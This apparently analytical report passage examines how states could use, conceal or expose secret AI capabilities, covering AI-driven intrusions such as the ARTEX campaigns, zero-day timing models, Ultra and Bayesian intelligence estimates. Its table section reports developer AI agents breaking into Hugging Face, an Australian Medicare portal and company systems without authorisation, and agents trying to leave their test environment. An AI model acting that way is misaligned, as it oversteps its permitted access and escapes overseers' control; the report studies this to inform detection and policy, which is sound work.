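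Anthropic warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because individuals with AI can run campaigns that recently required many skilled people. A state can therefore use a good model without standing out from criminals who have the same one.

### When a state runs its own model

A state that runs its own model on its own computers avoids the developer's scrutiny. Nobody outside can ban its accounts, count its requests or compare what goes into the model with what comes out. Investigators can still examine the target's records and may get hold of the attacker's servers.

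In the autumn of 2026 they learned a lot this way about ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents through an intrusion. A Chinese engineer had released it that summer to help organisations test their defences, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. ARTEX can run on several AI models but is not a model itself.

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike traced ARTEX attacks to a group with links to China that it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of the organisations. It also recovered transcripts in which a person gave the agents instructions in Chinese, which leaves little doubt that AI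 took part. Most of the work ran on DeepSeek's models, but the group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, even with the transcripts.

The agents used familiar methods, and some of their success had little to do with AI. In one intrusion into a Greek government body, the operator supplied keys from a file exported in 2022, and the organisation had probably never changed those keys. An earlier theft could explain much of the intrusion's success.

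Speed is also ambiguous evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) describes another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, that used ARTEX to get into the software company ConnectWise and then tried to enter its customers' systems. The group made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against more than 2,250 of these systems. No person could work that fast, but simple password-guessing programs have done so for decades. Quick decisions suited to an unfamiliar network, such as finding another way in soon after the first one fails, point more clearly to AI.

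The people directing an attack can leave traces too. Help Net Security reports that the attackers in a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America left comments in Chinese in their files and restarted their server mostly during business hours. Kaspersky, which found these traces, did not attribute the campaign to a known group. Google's researchers found another automated attack system on an exposed test server, with notes in Russian and data stolen from French websites. According to Realitatea.net's *Google* (2026), the notes do not prove that the Russian state was involved, or even that the attackers were in Russia.

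American agencies were among the next reported victims. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used ARTEX to enter systems at several agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Republic World reports that officials and specialists found the cluster of simultaneous intrusions unusual. Either AI or a larger team of hackers would explain it.

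Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* gives several reasons for caution. An FBI alert about ARTEX on 13 November did not connect the program to these breaches or blame China for them. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet, so finding the program does not show who used it. The CIA system was unclassified, and investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive. The Chinese embassy denied the accusations.

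If the accusations are right, China failed to keep secret that these systems had been broken into, that it was involved, and that AI was used. It did not necessarily reveal how good its best models are, because ARTEX works by trying large numbers of known flaws that the target has not fixed, and China could have held back a much stronger model.

One attacker using zero-days in several unrelated, well-defended products within a few weeks would be better evidence of such a model. Even then, the attacker might have bought the flaws or saved them up over years. An analyst could be more confident if some of the flaws existed only in software released a few days earlier, because nobody could have stockpiled those.

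### How long discovery took in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing also entered real systems without authorisation. The resulting investigations produced unusually exact dates. The table counts time from the first entry and uses Australian dates for the Medicare portal, a government website with statistics on Australia's public health insurance.

| System and date of entry | What somebody learned | When | Time after entry |
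|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents | 16 July | 5 days |
| | OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests | 20 July | 9 days |
| | OpenAI told the public | 21 July | 10 days |
| A customer of Modal Labs, July | The public learned of a second victim of the same agents | 28 July | about 2 weeks |
| Medicare portal, 19 June (18 June in the United States) | OpenAI recorded the breach | by 12 August | 8 weeks at most |
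| | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| | The Australian government told the public | 24 September | 14 weeks |
| Three companies, May | The public learned that Google's Gemini had entered their systems | by 24 September | under 5 months |

Hugging Face caught the agents with an AI system that sorts security warnings, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI did not know that its own agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed the second victim in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

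Australia's systems did not detect the Medicare breach. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the breach in a later review of billions of test and training runs, then took almost another month to email the agency. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff read it about 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, wanted investigators to examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

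The Insider reports the Google case in *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* and describes Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

None of these intrusions was a state operation, so the delays do not show how long a rival would need to catch a state. The developers had not planned the intrusions and eventually admitted them. A state would not have emailed Australia, which might then never have learned of the breach. A careful operator might also have been less conspicuous than the agents at Hugging Face, which carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. However, the Medicare agent did little in the portal, and OpenAI found no sign that it had set up lasting access. A spy service usually wants to return, which gives the target more chances to notice.

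The table also leaves out undiscovered intrusions, so the typical delay is probably longer than it suggests. The cases still show that a target can miss an AI agent completely, and that even the agent's owner may take weeks to find out what it did.

They also show that a state might expose its model by accident. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents tried to leave their test environment on 9 July, two days before they attacked Hugging Face. A ministry testing a secret hacking model could lose control of it in the same way, and a foreign company might discover the model before the ministry decided to use it.

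### Open combat

A state hit by an air strike usually knows who carried it out, but may not know whether AI chose the target. Good intelligence, a larger planning staff or years of preparation could lead to the same strike. AI inside a weapon is easier to detect. If drones kept coordinating after defenders jammed their radio links, the defenders would suspect that the drones were making their own decisions, and could examine the chips and software in the wreckage.

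The public learned of AI's use in the American operations of 2026 from journalists, not from anything visible on the battlefield. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February, almost six weeks later, that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation through the software company Palantir. Claude's contribution remained unclear, and Anthropic would not discuss particular operations.

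News came much faster in the war with Iran. The United States and Israel began their strikes on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within about a day, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. A few days later, the Washington Post reported that Claude was part of Maven, the military's targeting system, and had helped suggest and rank hundreds of targets. On 11 March, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, publicly confirmed that his forces were using AI to sift data and said humans made the final decisions about what to strike.

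The shorter delay probably had more to do with politics than with the fighting. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already public, so reporters were asking about Claude and officials had reasons to talk. Iran could see that the Americans had struck about 1,000 targets in the first day, but could not have worked out from the strikes how many of them Claude had suggested. The press reports did not establish that number either, or how often officers rejected Claude's suggestions, or how much slower the campaign would have been without it.

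## When using a secret capability is worth the risk of exposure

A state that uses a secret AI model to break into a network may alert the victim, who can then close the route it used. But if the state waits for a more important occasion, the victim may close the route anyway. Generals and spymasters faced the same choice long before AI. *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), treats cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as versions of one problem, because each can surprise an opponent but each surprise risks revealing the method behind it.

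One of Axelrod's examples is a dice game in which waiting for a better roll costs money. A player who accepts any roll gains $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average gain to $8.25, but waiting for a six results in an average loss of $3 because the waiting costs more than the six pays.

### The model

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev adapted the problem to hacking. They consider a state that has a way into a particular target's computers, such as a zero-day or an insider, and must decide each year whether to use it. The state knows how high the stakes are this year, but for later years it knows only how likely different levels are.

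| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| s | Stakes | What the state would gain by using the capability now |
| T | Threshold | The lowest stakes at which the state uses it |
| S | Stealth | The probability that the capability still works next year if the state uses it now |
| P | Persistence | The probability that it still works next year if the state holds it back |
| w | Discount | What a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today |
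| V | Value | What the capability is worth to the state, counting all expected future gains |

The value is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [E(s | s ≥ T) + wSV] + Pr(s < T) × wPV

E(s | s ≥ T) is the average stakes in years when the stakes reach the threshold T. In those years the state collects the gain and has a probability S of still having the capability, worth V, a year later. In other years it gains nothing but keeps the capability with the higher probability P.

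Axelrod and Iliev compared thresholds by calculating the value of each. A short rule gives the same answer. If the stakes today are s, using the capability is worth s + wSV and holding it back is worth wPV. At the best threshold the state is indifferent between the two, so T + wSV = wPV, and therefore:

T = w(P − S)V

P − S is the extra risk of losing the capability by using it. Multiplying this risk by V gives the expected loss, which w discounts because it falls in the future. The state should use the capability when today's gain is larger than this discounted loss. V is the capability's value under the best threshold, so T and V have to be solved together.

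The rule matches the paper's own figures. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the stakes are the roll of a die, w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. In their table, the value is highest, at 5.77, when the state acts on a three or better. Under the rule, the threshold is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the lowest roll worth acting on is a three.

Stealth and persistence both make a capability more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. A persistent capability will stay secret while unused, so the state can wait. If the capability is also stealthy, it will stay secret even after it is used, so the state gains little by waiting.

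### A worked example

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, w is 1, so that later gains count in full, and S is 0.3. This value of S is realistic for a zero-day. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days, and if the daily risk of discovery were constant, about 31% of such attacks would last a year.

The stakes then reach the threshold with probability 1 − T, and average (1 + T)/2 when they do. Putting these into the equation for V and using the rule for T gives:

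T = k − √(k² − 1), where k = (1 − S)/(P − S)

For P = 0.9, k is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and T is about 0.57. For P = 0.5, k is 3.5 and T is about 0.15.

| Persistence P | Best threshold T | Chance of using it in a given year | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 43% | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.73 |

A state that expects its rivals to catch up soon should therefore use its secret sooner and on less important occasions. When P is 0.5, it should let only the least important occasions pass. Using the capability every year, however important the occasion, would give a value of 0.71. Waiting for more important occasions is worth a third more than that when P is 0.9, but almost no more when P is 0.5.

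In this example, waiting too long also loses more value than acting too early. A state that thinks P is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will set its threshold at 0.57 and lose about a fifth of the value it could have had. The opposite error loses about 15%. Discounting also favours early use. With w at 0.9, the threshold for P = 0.9 falls from 0.57 to 0.44.

Real stakes probably vary much more than the rolls of an ordinary die, because a war matters far more than an ordinary year of trade disputes. Axelrod and Iliev suggest a die that pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. If P is 0.9, S is 0.45 and w is 0.9, the best policy is to act on a three or better with the ordinary die, but to wait for at least the fifth face, worth 16, with the new one. They warn potential victims not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times, because an attacker may be saving its best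 methods.

### Stuxnet and the rare-earth embargo

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to several operations, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They think its persistence was low because it relied on four zero-days. If each of the four flaws an attack needs has a 90% chance of lasting another year, the chance that all four last is only 66%. Stuxnet's stealth was much better. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts while hiding the change from the control panel, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Under the model, when persistence is low, stealth is good and the stakes are high, it is best to act at once, and the attackers apparently did.

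The Stuxnet worm temporarily disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme by six months. It then spread beyond the plant. Its discovery broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer and alerted the operators of power stations and factories everywhere, including in the United States, to the threat. The attackers may not have weighed these effects properly.

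China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010 involved the same trade-off as a hacking operation. China supplied 97% of the world's exports of these metals, which electronics makers need. It cut them off during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used its leverage on a fairly small matter, when it could have kept that leverage for years.

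These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev had to infer stealth and persistence from the same events they were explaining. For example, they suggested that the Chinese army hacked American companies when the stakes were only moderate because it expected its methods to have either low persistence or, against careless targets, high stealth. The model can fit almost any decision when both values are unknown and can be adjusted.

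### Ultra

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from deciphered German messages, especially those sent with the Enigma machine. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read thousands of messages a day at the operation's peak. Allied commanders acted on this intelligence for years, yet Germany kept using Enigma until it surrendered in 1945.

The British gave the Germans other ways to explain their losses. Before attacking a supply convoy bound for North Africa, they usually sent an aircraft over it so that the ships' crews would think the aircraft had found them. Early reports based on the decrypts attributed the information to an invented spy called Boniface. In the model, a cover story raises S but reduces the immediate gain. In the worked example with P at 0.9, raising S from 0.3 to 0.6 for one use is worth 0.3 × 0.94, or about 0.28. A commander should accept the delay of a cover flight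 if it reduces the immediate gain by less than that.

Cover stories also limited what commanders could do, and they did not always work. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to round up German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two alone so that the sweep would look less complete, but British warships came across both by chance and attacked them. The German navy investigated and concluded that its cipher was secure. It reached the same conclusion after investigating again in 1943, when its submarines were suffering heavy losses. The investigators preferred other explanations, such as spies, radar and radio direction-finding. These were credible because the Allies had good radar and direction-finding.

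According to one story, Churchill let the Luftwaffe destroy much of Coventry in November 1940 rather than reveal that he knew of the raid. Axelrod noted that the writer Anthony Cave Brown believed this, while the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn did not. The story is therefore poor evidence of how far the British would go to protect Ultra.

Germany could also disrupt this intelligence without knowing that Britain had it. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read most of their messages for about ten months. The wider public learned of Ultra only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped to distribute the intelligence, published a book about it.

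An AI that breaks codes or analyses stolen documents at home would share Ultra's greatest advantage. Unlike a hacking model, it would leave nothing on the victim's machines. The state could also send a patrol to find what the model had already deduced, so that the patrol appeared to be the source, as the British did with aircraft.

Other conditions have changed. German experts thought nobody could break Enigma on a large scale, whereas any competent security service in 2026 knows AI can find flaws in software. Germany also could not easily replace tens of thousands of cipher machines during the war. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, although many owners take months to install it.

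### How long a zero-day lasts

The research organisation RAND reported in 2017 that privately held zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average (The Intercept, 2017). About a quarter survived for a decade or more, while another quarter lasted less than 18 months. A constant yearly risk would produce roughly this pattern and put P at about 0.87. RAND also estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws within a year.

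Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disagreed with RAND's figure and said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average life was closer to one year. That would put P at about 0.37. In the worked example, the best threshold is about 0.52 with RAND's figure and about 0.05 with Brown's, so a state that believed Brown would have used almost every flaw as soon as it could.

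AI has since made flaws much easier to find. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and for most of 2025 such discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 alone found more than 500.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with authors from the American standards agency NIST, measured the effect on public records. From January to October 2026, 89,749 flaws were disclosed, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old, the kind an intelligence service might have been keeping, ran at 6 to 11 times their 2025 rate from July to October 2026.

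Nobody has repeated RAND's study, but these figures allow a rough guess. Suppose the chance that someone else finds a hoarded flaw has risen as much as reports of old, severe flaws have. A yearly risk of 5.7% becomes about 30% if the rate rises sixfold, and 48% if it rises elevenfold. This alone would lower P from 0.94 to between 0.52 and 0.70, and the best threshold in the example from 0.65 to between 0.16 and 0.31.

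That guess could easily exaggerate the change. Lbath and colleagues know the age of the flaw for most records on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but for only 2% to 3% of other records. A service also keeps the flaws it expects others to miss. And a reported flaw stays useful until somebody repairs it. By November, maintainers had fixed only 5% of the flaws that Anthropic had sent them directly in bulk.

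### Whether different searchers find the same flaws

A flaw that a state keeps secret is more likely to be found by others if AI systems tend to find the same flaws. Linux developers think they do, and the Linux kernel documentation requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often report such bugs on the same day. In May, according to PC Gamer, Linux creator Linus Torvalds told developers that if they had found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too". In October, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the web programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended.

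Experimental results are more mixed. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models produced 110 findings in Windows, covering 70 distinct flaws. The findings overlapped considerably, but the models found only 58 of the 228 known flaws in the reference set. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheaper models on flaws that AI had already discovered. Together, over repeated attempts, the models could rediscover most of them, but the researchers had given them the files that contained the flaws, which is much easier than searching a whole program.

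*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on attackers. It compares the large American firms that received early access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, and the probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when the firm disclosed it fell by about 70%.

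Mosk also found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the proportion fell largely because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The fall therefore doesn't mean that Mythos took away 70% of the attackers' zero-days. An intelligence service may have been holding some of the flaws that nobody was attacking, but public records can't show how many.

The model predicts that owners of zero-days will hurry to use them if they expect to lose them. A forum post from the weeks after the Mythos announcement, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, raised this possibility but gave three reasons to doubt it: AI may not find the most valuable flaws, an important enough occasion may still be worth waiting for, and an agency that expects to get an AI model like Mythos may worry less about its old stock. The author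 claims no expertise in security, but the first reason corresponds to a high P and the second to skewed stakes.

So far there is no visible rush. Lbath and colleagues examined the American government's list of exploited flaws and found that each year since 2022, attacks began on or before the day of disclosure in 24% to 30% of the cases they counted, with no trend. Their 2026 data for this measure end in mid-July, and the list would not show a burst of espionage that nobody had noticed.

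### Losing a flaw and losing the system that finds flaws

A state that bought a zero-day from a broker loses its investment when the victim repairs the flaw. A state with a model that finds zero-days can look for another. If replacing a lost flaw costs c, and c is less than V, then c is all that the state loses, and the rule becomes:

T = w(P − S)c

With P at 0.9, S at 0.3 and c at 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.06, so the state can use individual flaws on fairly unimportant targets.

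Replacing an attack lost to exposure costs more than running the model that finds the flaws. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) distinguish a flaw from an exploit chain, which combines flaws and techniques to give an attacker reliable access under real conditions. They argue that cheaper bug finding doesn't bring the price of such a chain down to the cost of running a model, because the attack also has to be reliable and hard to detect. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a working attack on an iPhone.

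Nor will the state necessarily run out of flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool that new code keeps refilling. Leaving aside flaws that disappear for other reasons, the pool settles at:

Undiscovered flaws = new flaws per year ÷ discovery rate

If programmers add 1,000 flaws a year and the discovery rate is 0.1 a year, the pool settles at 10,000 flaws and each lasts ten years on average. If AI raises the rate tenfold, the pool shrinks to 1,000 and the average flaw lasts one year. The state then gains much less from hoarding each flaw, but programmers still add 1,000 a year for its model to find.

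A rival that learns of the model must still search its own software for flaws, preferably with an equally good model, and then install the repairs. In this respect the secret is less fragile than Ultra, which Germany could have ended by changing its ciphers. But the warning would let the rival start searching, which would threaten every flaw the state holds at once. A state should therefore be more willing to risk losing one flaw than to attack in a way that reveals the model, for example by using many unrelated zero-days within a few weeks.

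The state may soon lose its lead even if it never uses the model. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Robert Joyce (2026), a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, expected adversaries to match Mythos within six to eighteen months of its announcement. Lbath and colleagues report that Z.ai's GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, came out four months after selected firms received Mythos. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models have usually taken about eight months to catch up with closed ones.

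Once rivals have a similar model, how long a secret way into a system lasts depends on the target. A browser maker with good AI tools can repair its product quickly. Joyce worries more about industrial controllers and old business software that nobody has updated for years. A secret way into one of those might last much longer than the lead in AI.

### Where the model is too simple

Axelrod and Iliev treat stealth as a fixed number, but each use can add to the victim's suspicions. A victim may put one interception down to luck but start an inquiry after the tenth. Suppose that stealth is 0.6 for the first use and 0.3 for every later one, with P at 0.9 and the other numbers as before. The best threshold is then 0.51 for the first use and 0.57 afterwards, so the state should be more selective after the first use. The state can also choose how conspicuous each use is, since copying one mailbox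 is less likely to alert a victim than shutting down a power station.

The model also covers only one user. If two states hold the same flaw, either can make it useless to both by using it. Suppose that the flaw survives a year with probability 0.9 if neither uses it, 0.3 if one does and 0.1 if both do. If each state knows the other is making the same calculation, both should set a threshold of about 0.15 instead of 0.57. A single rival with the same flaw therefore lowers the threshold as much as cutting persistence from 0.9 to 0.5 would. This incentive to use the flaw sooner is weaker if the two states' AI models find different flaws, which is one reason the evidence on overlap matters. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a proper treatment would need game theory.

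They also assume that the stakes don't depend on what the state does, although an attack can turn a minor dispute into a crisis. Axelrod had pointed out another difficulty in 1979. If a capability loses value with each year rather than with each event, it loses much of its value during a long peace. The state may then prefer to use it for a modest purpose, such as influencing a rival's choice of weapons, instead of waiting for a war that may never come.

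In the model, a capability stops working once the victim discovers it, but a real victim may pretend not to have noticed. During the Second World War, Britain used some of the German spies it caught to send false reports to Berlin, where their controllers continued to trust them. The company whose mailbox a state is reading could likewise plant false plans in it. The state would think its secret had survived and would act on the planted material when the stakes were highest. A discovered capability can therefore leave its owner worse off than if it had none, and a state that counts every year without signs of discovery as proof of stealth will overestimate S.

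## From scattered signs to an estimate, and how estimates fail

A satellite picture, a chip order and a report from a human source may each suggest a covert AI programme without proving that it exists. Analysts have to decide how much each sign should change their minds, then tell a minister how likely it is that the programme exists and how good its model might be. American agencies express likelihood in fixed phrases. Under a 2015 directive, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts usually reach such figures by judgement, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps to show when that judgement is sound.

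### One sign, then another

Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a covert programme. She then learns of a large, unexplained order for chips. She thinks such an order would appear in 80% of countries with a programme and in 10% of countries without one.

Imagine 1,000 countries like this one. Fifty have a programme, and 40 of those place the order. Of the 950 without a programme, 95 also place it. So 40 of the 135 countries that place the order have a programme, and the probability that this country has one is now about 30%. The order is eight times as common among countries with a programme, but there are so many more countries without one that they still place most of the orders.

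The same calculation in terms of odds is:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with a programme ÷ chance without one)

The old odds are 5 to 95 and the ratio is 8, so the new odds are 40 to 95. If a second sign is independent of the first and just as reliable, it multiplies the odds by 8 again, making them 320 to 95, or about 77%. An American analyst could now call the programme "likely".

A missing sign is also evidence. If the analyst would have seen any order but saw none, the probability falls from 5% to about 1%.

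Nobody has a list of past covert AI programmes to calculate the 80% and the 10% from, so an analyst has to guess them from other kinds of programme. If 20% of innocent countries place such orders, rather than 10%, the probability of a covert programme is 17% after one sign and 46% after two. The starting probability (the prior) matters at least as much. The table's last column covers two signs that partly share a cause.

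| Prior | One sign | Two independent signs | Two related signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 13% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 43% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 78% |

Two analysts can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether the programme exists.

### Signs with a common cause

In practice, signs are seldom independent. A country building an ordinary commercial cloud buys chips, connects a large power supply and hires engineers, so an analyst who has seen one of these signs should expect the others even if there is no secret programme.

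In the last column of the table, half of the innocent countries that place the chip order also build a large power connection, as do 90% of the guilty ones. With a 5% prior, that leaves 36 guilty countries and about 48 innocent ones showing both signs. The probability that a country showing both is guilty is therefore 43%, even though the power connection would be as strong evidence as the chip order if the analyst had seen it alone.

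Reports can also share an origin. If a newspaper prints a rumour, a human source repeats it and a friendly foreign service passes it on, the analyst has three reports but only one piece of evidence. Epoch AI's two estimates of chip smuggling had a milder form of this problem because they drew on some of the same newspapers.

A second sign is stronger evidence if the innocent explanation for the first doesn't also explain the second. A commercial cloud business would explain both chip purchases and a new power line, but not a stolen page of test results showing that a model had broken into well-defended networks.

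### Deception

A deceiver can make separate signs agree. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England and supported the fiction with dummy equipment, false radio traffic and reports from German spies whom Britain had turned. These signs all pointed to a landing near Calais, and Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the real invasion.

In the worked example, suppose that 2% of innocent countries fake both signs because they want rivals to think they have a programme. The probability that a country showing both signs is guilty then falls from 77% to about 53%. If these countries can fake every sign the analyst looks for, looking for more signs doesn't solve the problem, because 19 of the 950 innocent countries will always show all of them. Even if all 50 guilty countries do too, the probability can't rise above 72%.

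States hide the signs of a programme more often than they fake them. If they hide chip orders so well that only 20% of countries with a programme show one, seeing an order raises the probability that a country has a programme from 5% to just under 10%. Seeing none lowers it only to about 4.5%. A search that finds nothing is then almost worthless as evidence that there is no programme, though it may still reassure a minister.

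In 1998, India hid several signs of its planned nuclear tests at once. American satellites had spotted preparations for an earlier test in 1995, and American diplomats had confronted the Indian government with the evidence. The confrontation helped to stop that test but also taught India what the satellites could see. Three years later, Indian engineers worked largely at night and tidied the site before satellites passed, while officials gave the Americans the impression that no test was imminent. The tests surprised the United States. An official review also blamed analysts for assuming that India's new government would not do what its party had promised in the election.

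In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI. He suggests that it could disguise a large cluster's electricity use as an aluminium smelter's, and that it may set some of its official computing targets low to avoid provoking Washington. He concludes that the United States may discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. This is plausible, but he offers no past case in which the delay was that long.

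### From compute to capability

An analyst who is sure that a programme exists still has to estimate how good its model is, and compute allows only a rough estimate. Suppose a hidden cluster appears to have 100,000 H100e, and this figure is accurate to within a factor of two, so the true number is between 50,000 and 200,000. The analyst must also guess how efficiently the team trains its models. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a team one year ahead of what the analyst assumes will get three times as much out of each chip, while a team one year behind will get a third as much. The cluster could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from about 17,000 to 600,000 H100e used at the efficiency the analyst assumed.

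National totals are even less useful. Harithas estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. But the largest American training runs he considered used about 100,000 chips, or roughly 2% of China's total. He argues that the total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. He thinks it can for now, but would struggle by 2030, when a single leading model might need millions.

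Comparisons of computing power can also mislead when the figures assume different levels of arithmetic precision. Harithas compares China's target of 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) with 8,840 exaflops at the leading American laboratories, a gap of about thirty to one. He credits each H100 with 4 petaflops (0.004 exaflops), which is its speed in very low-precision arithmetic. Chinese official totals usually refer to 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and much slower. An H100 reaches only about 0.07 petaflops at that precision. If the Chinese target follows the usual convention, the same American chips would provide about 150 exaflops, which is half the target rather than thirty times as much.

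AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a focus on chips could cause both false positives and false negatives. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. Or it might miss a powerful new model architecture because no unusual build-up of chips accompanied it. The article recommends watching algorithms, architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data as closely as hardware. This would help, but an agency would usually need a human source or stolen files to do it.

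Outdated information also causes errors. If a report on a rival's methods is 18 months old and the methods have become three times as efficient each year since, the rival now needs only about a fifth of the compute that the report implies.

### The surprise over DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

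DeepSeek had hidden very little. In May 2024 it had published V2, which used several efficiency methods that it would use again. On 20 November it released a preview of its reasoning model and claimed results close to those of an early version of o1. On 26 December it published V3, the base model for R1, with a long technical report. An analyst who read these publications would have known V3's design, the number of chips used to train it and roughly what DeepSeek would release next.

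The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations still "professed to have been surprised", as did many leading developers. It inferred that American intelligence had given no adequate warning. That may be true, but the officials could also have ignored a warning, which would probably have been classified. Either way, the failure was in reading and passing on public information.

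Much of the public shock was about a cost of less than $6 million, which people compared with the billions that American companies were spending. In V3's technical report, DeepSeek reached this figure by pricing 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips at a rental rate of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with earlier American export rules. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all.

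In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000 in computing. The low figures may therefore be accurate for the final training runs, but they exclude the cost of building a company that could carry them out. AI Frontiers repeats the claim that R1 cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. This is probably right for the final run, but the evidence is much weaker for the whole effort.

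Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the time that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. He had an interest in this conclusion because he wanted the United States to keep its export controls, but the dates and published costs broadly support it.

The published method behind R1 was more original than the model's abilities. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, but had kept its method secret. DeepSeek found a method that worked and published it. It also showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first copying worked examples. An American analyst should have concluded that a capable Chinese laboratory could reproduce a leading American advance within months,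 largely regardless of how many chips China had.

### What released models show

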